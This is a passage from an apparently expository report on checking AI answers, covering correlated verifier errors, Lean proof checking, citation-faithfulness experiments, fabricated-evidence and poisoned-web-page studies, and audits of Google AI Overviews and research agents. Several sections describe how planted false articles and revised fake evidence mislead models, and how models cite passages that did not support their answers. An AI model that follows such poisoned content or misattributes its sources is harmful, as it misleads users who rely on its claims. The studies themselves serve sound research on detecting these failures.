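With the same correlation, no number of extra judges would bring the total above about 2.6. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. A verdict counted as right if it matched the one that most of 100 human annotators gave. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the judges might do better on clearer material. If two verifiers each missed 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.39 between them, about 10% of errors would get past both.

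The gain from verification also depends on how different the verifier is from the generator. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from another model family brought larger gains than self-checks or checks within a family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Recall measured on one generator's errors, or on errors invented for a test, may therefore overestimate recall on another generator's errors.

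### The precedent in software

Engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority result becomes the output. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

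Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two tests, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, to find out whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. About half of all the faults occurred in at least two programs, and programs from different universities shared faults.

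Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. They also noted that their result came from one small program and might not hold for others.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs that AI agents wrote from the same specification. Forty-eight versions passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Using different agents, models and programming languages did not remove the overlap. Many versions made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

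Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. One version failed 10,469 times, which accounted for more than half of the single-version average, and the other two members of a group could outvote it. The worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one version made but kept those that two or more shared, and a panel of AI verifiers can be expected to do the same.

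Independence is also hard to confirm when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has a verifier that does not share a language model's weaknesses. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes a statement and its proof in formal notation, and a small program called the kernel tests whether the proof follows from the rules of logic. A language model may accept a faulty argument because it is fluent, but the kernel checks only the logic. Any mistake the kernel makes comes from a bug in its code, which has little to do with the mistakes a model tends to make in mathematics.

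Researchers already use Lean as a checking stage. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its September 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, fully in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge, released three results with Lean proofs at about the same time. He held back another because the check had not finished.

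According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions reach a maximum, meaning that at some point x the function is at least as high as at every other point. Reversing the order of "some x" and "every y" changes the statement to say that for every point y, there is some point x where the function is at least as high as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y. Lean will accept a proof of it, even though the proof doesn't show that the function reaches a maximum. In a pilot study, 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean changed the meaning in some way.

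Translation can hide the errors the check is meant to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that the system handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake that stopped the Lean version from compiling, so the software corrected it, and Lean then tested a step the student had not written.

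The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's original developer Leonardo de Moura, explains that the disproof passed two checkers by exploiting one bug in the official kernel and an unrelated one in a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. A third checker had the same bug as the official kernel because part of its code was ported from the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days and promised to invest in more independent checkers. A Lean presentation from the month before the disproof points out that disagreement between independent kernels can expose bugs that would go unnoticed with either one alone.

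Most claims in AI answers are not theorems, so Lean cannot check them. Logic alone cannot establish, for example, that Berlin is Germany's capital. The nearest equivalents for everyday claims are checks that replace judgment with a calculation or a test, such as re-adding a column of figures or running a command to see whether it works.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if the losses it prevents are greater than what it costs. Let L be the average loss when someone relies on a false claim, c the cost of checking one claim, and d the cost of dealing with one flag. The rule, per claim, is:

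L × [prs − (1 − p)fh] > c + d × [pr + (1 − p)f]

The left side is the net reduction in errors multiplied by the loss per error. The right side is the cost of the check plus the cost of handling every flag, including false alarms.

Suppose checking a claim costs 1 cent and handling a flag costs $5 of someone's time. With the earlier verifier and an error rate of 10%, checking 1,000 claims removes a net 63 errors and produces 125 flags. The total cost is $635, so the check is worthwhile if a false claim costs more than about $10. At an error rate of 2%, the check removes a net of fewer than five errors and is worthwhile only if a false claim costs more than about $73. At 1%, it adds more errors than it removes, so it isn't worthwhile however much a false claim costs.

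In this example, nearly all the money goes on handling flags, so a verifier with fewer false alarms would save much more than a cheaper one. The loss L also varies between claims. In an answer about a drug, a wrong dose could injure someone, while a wrong publication year for a trial might not matter. Checking only the claims that a decision depends on raises L and lowers the total cost.

When a verifier is expensive to run, a cheaper one can check answers first. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) tests a method that uses two small models as weak verifiers. The method kept both false acceptances and false rejections within a target of 25% on four sets of questions. Neither small model alone met that target on any of the sets, and the method cost less than using either one. However, a 25% target is too loose for many uses.

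*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with cheap classifiers that grade texts against set criteria and give a confidence score. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers. Using a classifier first and sending its uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money, but this combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The language models were mostly wrong in the same places as the classifiers, so they could correct few of the classifiers' errors.

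### How a stored error is reused

A false claim causes a greater loss if the system saves it, because later pages and answers can repeat it, as with the wiki's advice on passwords. If the original source did not support the claim, a good support check could have caught it at first. Once another answer cites the saved page, that page supports the claim, so a support check can no longer remove the error.

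*The Faithfulness Gap* warns that a mathematical theorem with a missing condition can enter a shared library, where other proofs build on it. The proof checker Lean will correctly confirm that each new proof follows from the stored theorem, even though the condition is still missing.

Errors also accumulate when an answer combines several stored claims. If 10% of stored claims are false and the errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on ten claims has a 65% chance of relying on at least one false one. If a check reduces the error rate to 3.7%, the chance is still 31%.

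A wrong verdict can be reused in the same way as a wrong claim. Over five rounds, Jin and colleagues gave the verifier's verdict and explanation back to the model that had answered. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. Repeating a check does not help much if each round uses the same evidence and the previous round's verdict.

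Under the cost rule, a saved claim counts once for each time someone will rely on it. If ten later answers will use a page, an error on it does roughly ten times as much harm as the same error in an answer that one person reads and discards. A check that is too expensive to run on every answer may therefore be worth running before the system saves a page.

### Better models, careful readers and abstention

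The error formula partly supports the expectation that better generators will make checks unnecessary. When fewer than 1.4% of a generator's claims are false, the verifier in the example does more harm than good. Lu and colleagues also found that strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked them while writing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from one family of these models and 73% from another, compared with 1% to 2% from two older families.

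But verifiers can improve too. If the share of true claims flagged falls to 1% and correction harm to 10%, the break-even error rate drops from 1.4% to about 0.14%. A better generator also doesn't fix an out-of-date page. And the only way to know that a generator's error rate has fallen below the break-even point is to check at least a sample of its claims against good evidence. Better models are a reason to check fewer claims, choose them more carefully and avoid automatic corrections.

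Another objection is that citations let readers do the checking themselves. This is often best for an answer that one person will use once, because the reader knows which claims matter and how serious a mistake would be. But it works only to the extent that readers do check, which experiments need to measure. If a reader opens one citation in ten and spots 80% of the errors there, the recall for the whole answer is 8%. Readers of a widely shared report would also repeat each other's work, whereas its publisher could check each claim once. And a reader who only compares the claim with the cited page is doing a support check, which has the same limit as any other support check.

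A model can also abstain by leaving out claims it is unsure of, in effect acting as its own verifier. This requires no second system and no corrections, so it cannot turn a true claim into a false one. It works if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and confidence does carry some information. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the classifiers tended to be less confident in their wrong verdicts on six of the seven sets of texts with graded scales.

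Abstaining is an easy way to remove doubtful claims, but it doesn't remove errors that a model makes with confidence, and another model may miss those too. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at one classifier's most confident errors and found that 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated them, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. To find confident errors, a verifier needs evidence that the generator did not have or did not use, such as a newer edition of the manual or the result of running the code.

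## Experiments on how models use true and false sources

A support check compares an answer with its source, so its value depends partly on how the model uses sources. Some researchers edit documents in small ways that should not affect the citations, then check whether the citations change. Others put false information into the documents and measure how far the answers follow it.

### The planting test

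The planting test looks for one kind of unfaithful citation by altering the documents:

1. The model answers a question from a set of retrieved passages and cites some of them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The same model answers the same question again, with the altered passage among its documents.
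4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

If the model cites the altered passage, it has probably just matched words rather than relied on the passage's content. The copied words mean very little by themselves, and the passages that the model first cited are still in its input.

Wallat and colleagues introduced the test in December 2024, using Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered 1,444 real user questions, with five short Wikipedia passages for each. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, it named Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original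 two.

The published version, by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, gives these counts for three kinds of altered passage:

| Altered passage | Tests | Original words came back | Model cited the altered passage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
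| Cited in the first answer for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's best-known result, that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness, comes from the relevant passages that the first answer had not cited. The percentage covers only the reruns in which the model repeated its original words, because the researchers could not otherwise match the statements. The 273 citations are 39% of all 702 tests.

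The researchers also checked whether the altered passages contained enough information to answer the question. Given only the altered passage, the model produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had passages it had originally cited. The difference suggests that most altered passages did not contain the answer, but the researchers had expected a much larger difference. Even with the original passages, the model usually worded its answer differently, so a test that looks for the same wording is noisy.

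### Repeating the test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 and added a control that the original lacked. A model might cite the altered passage for some reason other than the planted words. They therefore ran each test again without those words and subtracted one rate from the other:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

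For a relevant passage that the first answer did not cite, the control rate must be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the models then give the original answer again because the researchers set them to choose the most probable token at every step. For passages from unrelated questions, the researchers measured a control rate of 0.2% (17 of 7,625 cases).

The control mattered most for passages that the first answer had already cited for a different sentence. After planting, the base model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, down from 100% without planting. The rate without planting was 100% because the researchers had picked passages that were already cited. Without the control, the results after planting would have looked like overwhelming evidence of post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached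 to the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points, although only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

They tested four models with 7 billion parameters each. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other three were search agents that other groups had trained from it. All four received the same five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. This makes the test stricter than the original, since the model has to drop its first citation in order to cite the altered passage. The table gives the results for relevant passages that the first answer had not cited:

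| Dataset | Passages from | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The rates for web pages are much lower for every model. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the kind of text or the longer answers in that dataset caused this. Either way, a rate from one dataset describes a model's general behavior poorly.

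The comparison between models tests whether training for correct answers also improves citations, perhaps by teaching agents to read their sources more closely. The three agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards final answers that match a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan detected no improvement in citations. Their samples gave them an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, so they could have missed smaller ones. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did three points worse than the base model on web pages.

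The result is plausible because the reward does not depend on the citations, so an agent that finds the right answer gets the same credit whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one. But the experiment also prevented the agents from running their own searches, as they had learned to do. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The agents might cite differently when they can choose their own evidence.

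### What the 57% means

The 57% comes from an experiment on one model and one set of questions, and was the highest of its three results. Other researchers have nonetheless treated it as a general rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for instance, applies it to citations "in current attributed RAG systems".

The test measures how often planted words attracted a citation, so its result is also not a rate of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. A model may take its answer from a passage and cite that passage faithfully, yet cite a different one after the words are planted. A model may also answer from memory and cite the passage that fits best, and the test misses this if the planted words do not make another passage fit better. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than the test result. Khan and Bhuyan found that planting four words moved about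 one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions, and their summary that about one in seven is unfaithful has the same problem.

Their control does not overturn the 57%, though, because that figure came from relevant passages that the first answer had not cited. For those passages, the control rate is zero as long as the model gives the same answer to the same input. The artifact behind the 79% to 90% does not explain the original 55% either, because Wallat and colleagues counted only citations attached to the same statement.

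The gap between 57% and 14% probably has several causes. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average and could add another, whereas Khan and Bhuyan's models had to replace a citation. The planted words in the original test were often the answer itself, such as an actor's name, while Khan and Bhuyan chose the four consecutive words with the most letters. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every test, including those in which the planted words did not reappear. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so the gap is weak evidence about which model cites more faithfully.

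More charitably, the models may have cited the altered passage because they were following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan told them to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain some of the claim's words. This explanation is more plausible for "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a plot summary about the Joker than for an actor's name at the end of a Nixon speech. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many of their cases fit it.

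Evidence from inside a model supports the word-matching explanation. van Dort and Heuss, who had traced citations in Llama 3.1 8B to matching names, also strengthened and weakened the parts involved. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions and had almost no effect on the answers. Weakening other parts removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. When the model wrote an answer, its internal representation of that answer was not among the strongest influences on whether it added a citation. In this model, then, citing is at least partly separate from producing the answer.

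All of these experiments used models well behind the current frontier and gave them fixed passages. A frontier research agent chooses its own searches, can open another page when the first ones disagree, and may have been trained specifically to cite sources. Any of these differences could raise or lower the rate of post-rationalization. An agent that already has an answer in memory can also search for pages that confirm it. This kind of post-rationalization may matter more for research agents, but experiments with fixed passages exclude it, and the planting test cannot detect it because the test begins after the search has ended. The experiments show that a model can cite a passage because its words match the answer, even when the answer came from somewhere else, but they cannot show how often this happens in a frontier system.

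### Fabricated evidence for false claims

In the planting test, the answer often stays the same while the citation changes. When researchers alter the facts themselves, the answers change and often contradict what the model learned in training.

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how fabricated evidence affects a model's judgment. GPT-4.1 turned real news articles into 4,800 false claims on eight topics, at three levels of difficulty. The hard claims stayed close to the article but subtly changed its meaning. GPT-4.1 then wrote three pieces of supporting evidence for each claim and revised them over several rounds to make them more credible. For the claim that a solar eclipse could disrupt phone service across Latin America, the revised evidence described interviews with astronomers on Chile's national broadcaster.

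The models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or less counted as correct. These are the shares of hard claims that they judged correctly:

| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Evidence after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 99.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.9% | 93.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.6% | 98.0% | 25.8% |
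| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.9% | 86.1% | 16.8% |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 95.5% | 94.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 97.9% | 95.5% | 55.0% |

The first drafts of the evidence had little effect and made some models more sceptical, so the models did not accept just any text that agreed with the claim. The revised evidence misled all of them. GPT-5 did no better than some much smaller models. Qwen-turbo did worse when it reasoned before answering, perhaps because its reasoning built on the false evidence. Accuracy fell less on easier claims, but GPT-5's still dropped from 99.6% to 63.0%. Its accuracy on 250 false claims that had circulated in real life fell from 96.0% to 57.2%.

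Wan and colleagues also wrote 800 everyday questions related to the claims, such as whether to get vaccinated. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 29% of cases after seeing the evidence. They had chosen claims on which the evidence had already misled GPT-5, so the rate would be lower for randomly selected claims.

The models were not clearly unreasonable. Two misinformation experts rated 200 pieces of the evidence without looking anything up, and found 89.5% at least moderately credible. The models could not look anything up either, and their instructions asked for a judgment "based on the provided evidence". A person in that position might well have believed many of the claims. The experiment is stronger evidence that judging a document by how it reads is unreliable than that models are unusually easy to mislead.

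Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a model first reads each piece of evidence and adds a warning about its apparent purpose. With warnings from GPT-4.1, which had written the fabricated evidence, GPT-5's accuracy on hard claims recovered from 25.6% to 64.4%. GPT-5's own warnings raised it only to 47.5%. But every claim in the experiment was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the experiment did not measure how many true claims the warnings would cause models to reject.

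### Trial reports about impossible treatments

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on evidence that should have raised suspicion at once, unlike Wan and colleagues' evidence, which was meant to be convincing. The researchers started with 203 questions about medical treatments, each with reports of one or more randomized trials. A typical question asked whether, given these studies, an outcome was higher, lower or the same with a treatment as with an alternative. The researchers then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports with a made-up word, an unsuitable medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin.

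Mo and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. The models could answer "uncertain", and did so more often when they had only the question than when they also had the trial reports. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been right for the original treatment. Even when the models were told to be sceptical of the evidence, replacing the treatment increased the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Larger models were no more cautious than smaller ones, nor was a model trained on medical text.

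The models rarely recognized the problem in their written reasoning, which showed no sign that anything was wrong in up to 80% of responses about toxic substances. Some responses did question the evidence, including one that doubted a report of cocaine as part of an HIV treatment. Others treated the evidence as plausible. One model, given a SIM card as a treatment, suggested that the term might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another planned, without comment, to subtract the standard group's result from the "ladder" group's.

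Mo and colleagues studied how one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, internally represented the word "toaster" as it read trial reports in which a toaster was the treatment. They trained a simple classifier to tell medical treatments from everyday objects by the model's internal values. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently classed "toaster" as a treatment. The word did not shift fully when they scattered it through unrelated sentences from medical trials. The model's knowledge of toasters apparently had some effect at first, but the reports soon outweighed it.

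Accuracy can't be meaningfully measured in this experiment, because no real trial has compared a toaster with a drug. The question asked what the altered reports showed, and "lower" may even be a correct reading of them. The failure is giving that answer, without a warning, to someone who might act on it. Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In one, another model flagged implausible evidence. In the other, the model first answered from memory and was then given that answer alongside the reports. Both remedies led the models to recognize problems more often and answer "uncertain" slightly more often, but they still tended to accept the evidence.

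### False pages among true ones

In both experiments, the models saw only the false evidence. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested whether models with web access would look for something better. The researchers built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented people, organizations and events, so the models could not answer from memory. Six OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o3, answered 587 questions and could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results.

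That single article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The true information was still available, usually in several independent articles, while the false claims typically appeared in only one. The models rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and when they did, they often failed to combine what they found. They also remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

The result is not limited to small models or fixed passages, although models newer than GPT-5 may do better. On a real subject, a model's training may help it detect a false article, but in this artificial setting it could only compare articles with one another. Models face a similar limit on real questions about recent events or obscure subjects.

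A BBC reporter demonstrated the problem on the real web in early 2026 with a page that falsely ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the reporter's account. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews in Google's search results and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not accept it. The systems almost certainly found the page by searching, because a day is probably too short for a new page to enter a model's training data. Probably little else online contradicted it. One demonstration cannot show how often such pages succeed, but it confirms that the weakness exists outside laboratory tests.

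### Following a document or overriding it

An answer that took its ranking from the hot-dog page and cited that page would have been false, even though the citation was faithful. A model that follows its documents repeats their errors, but if it overrides a document from memory and still cites it, the citation is unfaithful because the document does not support what the model wrote.

Neither trusting memory nor following the document is always right. Memory gives the wrong answer if the model learned pandas before version 2 and the documentation has since been updated, but the right one if the only page on Germany's capital still names Bonn. In both cases the model has the same signal, a document that conflicts with what it learned. If either the model's memory or the document is right in each conflict, following the document produces fewer errors whenever documents are right more than half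 the time. This is likely in a well-maintained set of manuals but less certain on the open web, where someone may have written a page to mislead.

Some tests of models reward behavior that others penalize. A model that changed its answer whenever a cited document changed would easily meet one of Wallat and colleagues' requirements for a faithful citation, but it would also follow all the fabricated evidence in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Training a model only to stay close to its documents may therefore make it easier to mislead. Mo and colleagues consider faithfulness to documents generally desirable but say it is unclear where the boundary between faithfulness and safety should lie.

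A model can avoid part of the dilemma by reporting the conflict. It could write that the supplied trials report fewer deaths with mustard gas, but that mustard gas is a poison and the reports are probably wrong. That answer describes the trials accurately, with support from the sources, and warns the reader. For answers that come from memory, Wallat and colleagues suggest leaving out the citation or naming "model memory" as the source, which would at least avoid crediting a document for something it did not contribute.

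This works only if the model detects the conflict, and in these experiments models often failed to do so even when told to be sceptical. The model's memory also can't help if it contains nothing about the subject. In Shah and Ozgur's artificial webs, only a verifier that searched separately for a claim could have found the articles that contradicted it.

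## Audits of AI search and research tools

Researchers audit an AI product by asking it a set of questions and checking its answers and citations. Audits show how often people get a bad answer from a real product, whereas experiments with altered documents only reveal weaknesses in models. The most useful audits score whether answers are true separately from whether the cited sources support them, because a product can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. This happened with Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above its search results.

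### Truth and support in Google's AI Overviews

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Oumi's software entered 4,326 factual questions into Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

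Multiplying these figures puts the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported at about 54% in October (0.85 × 0.63) and 40% in February (0.91 × 0.44). Oumi reports 39% for February.

| Out of 100 answers | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Correct, not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

The newer version is better for people who read only the answer, but those who follow the links to confirm it will succeed less often. The change also makes a support check less useful for finding wrong answers. If every wrong answer also lacked full support, a perfect support check would have flagged 46 answers in October, 15 of them wrong, and 60 in February, 9 of them wrong. The share of flagged answers that were wrong would have dropped from 33% to 15%.

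Oumi used one AI judge for each property. GPT-5 compared the overview with a reference answer, checking only the question asked. HallOumi++, Oumi's own unreleased model, compared every claim in the overview with the cited sources. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* gives the example of an overview that had Dick Drago's age at death right but the date wrong. If the question asked only for the age, that overview counts as correct. The 91% is therefore not the share of claims that were true.

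This difference between the judges may also explain part of the trend. A single unsupported claim makes an overview fail the support test, so longer overviews fail more often. If 90% of claims have support and failures are independent, an overview with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with ten claims passes 35% of the time. Gemini 3 may have written longer overviews, but Oumi's account does not give their length. It does report that 67% of individual claims had support.

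The support test was also strict about where evidence could appear. Google's links often lead to a particular passage on a page. Oumi analysed only overviews whose links all did this, and assumed that Gemini had worked from those passages and the pages' titles and addresses. A claim supported elsewhere on the page could therefore count as unsupported. Staff checked HallOumi++ by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. That is encouraging, but 25 overviews are a small sample for a result that depends so heavily on one model.

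### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told The New York Times that the analysis had "serious holes". It used questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test set. Google objected that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong and that its questions differ from what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has about a quarter of the questions and uses fact-checked answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other.

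Wrong reference answers could affect the 85% and 91% figures, but they are unlikely to explain the rise, because both rounds used the same questions. They also have little effect on the support figures, because a claim's support depends on the cited passages, not the reference answer.

The objection about the choice of questions is stronger. The Decoder notes that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary test, and that its makers designed it for models without internet access. The error rate on ordinary searches is probably lower.

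The audit's most widely repeated conclusion, that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong, rests on questionable assumptions. Search Engine Land based it on Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. A 9% error rate would make 51 million of those answers wrong, but only if every search produced an overview. In a later audit of trending searches, only 13.7% did. At that rate, the total falls to about 7 million an hour, and even this assumes that people ask questions as hard as SimpleQA's.

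### An audit of trending searches

The 13.7% comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, who used searches that people were actually making. For 40 days in March and April 2026, their software collected trending searches from Google and ran them, 55,393 in all. It recorded 7,583 overviews and downloaded the pages they cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages:

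| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Support in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m., a time the pages give only for 2025 |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024, though another page says 2023 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, though the pages describe a flyby |
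| Not in any cited page | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS, which no page mentions |

The last three groups make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. This rate is a third of Oumi's, which partly supports Google's objection to the choice of questions. But Xu and colleagues also used whole pages, while Oumi used passages, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the questions.

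Every claim had support in only 41.9% of overviews, about the same share as in Oumi's audit. The overviews contained 13 claims on average, so although 11% of claims lacked support, 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. A reader comparing two audits has to check whether each reports its results per claim or per answer.

Part of the 11% unsupported rate comes from how the study collected pages. Xu and colleagues did not download pages from social media and video sites, so a claim that rested on a YouTube video counted as unsupported. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also change quickly, so an overview may have given the right temperature when someone searched, but the cited page had changed by the time the software downloaded it. For this reason, only 48% of claims in the climate category counted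 as supported.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. People checked 100 overviews and found that the program had missed 273 facts, about one in six, so nobody had tested those for support. They also checked 100 verdicts and disagreed with two, both too lenient.

Support was highest for health, at 94.8%. Xu and colleagues also rated the credibility of the cited websites and found that it had little relation to whether the overview reported them correctly. The audit did not test whether the claims were true.

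### Citations in research reports

Research agents write much longer answers and cite many more pages. Onweller and colleagues, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, published an audit of 14 models in May 2026. Each model wrote reports with web search, and software then tested every citation in three ways: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. Results for eight of the models show how far apart the three can be:

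| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

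For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked, so a program that only tests links would pass almost everything. Someone who opened a few links and glanced at the headings would also get a good impression. The last column, the paper's "factual accuracy", ranged from 39% to 77% for the eleven leading commercial models. Newer versions did not always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

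These percentages depend on three features of the method. The first is the judge, a language model that gave a score of 0 whenever it was uncertain. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but did not report how often its verdicts matched human judgments.

The results also depend on how much of each page the judge was given. For the relevance test, the software cut pages to their first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper does not mention a cut for the support test. If the software made the same cut there, the judge would have marked many sound citations of long documents as unsupported, because such documents often give their detailed results near the end.

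Third, by rule, a citation at the end of a passage covers all the sentences before it that have none of their own. Suppose a paragraph explains what a drug does, describes its history and then gives a trial result with a link to the trial. The rule assigns the link to all three sentences, so the first two may fail the check even though the writer meant the link only for the result. Counting only the last sentence would leave the other two without a source, so neither rule suits every paragraph.

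The software also scores each sentence separately against each source it cites. If a sentence compares prices in two countries and cites one page for each, neither page supports the whole sentence, so the software can count two failures. Xu and colleagues avoided this by comparing each claim with all the cited pages together. The 39% to 77% range may therefore understate how often a reader who opened every link would find the evidence.

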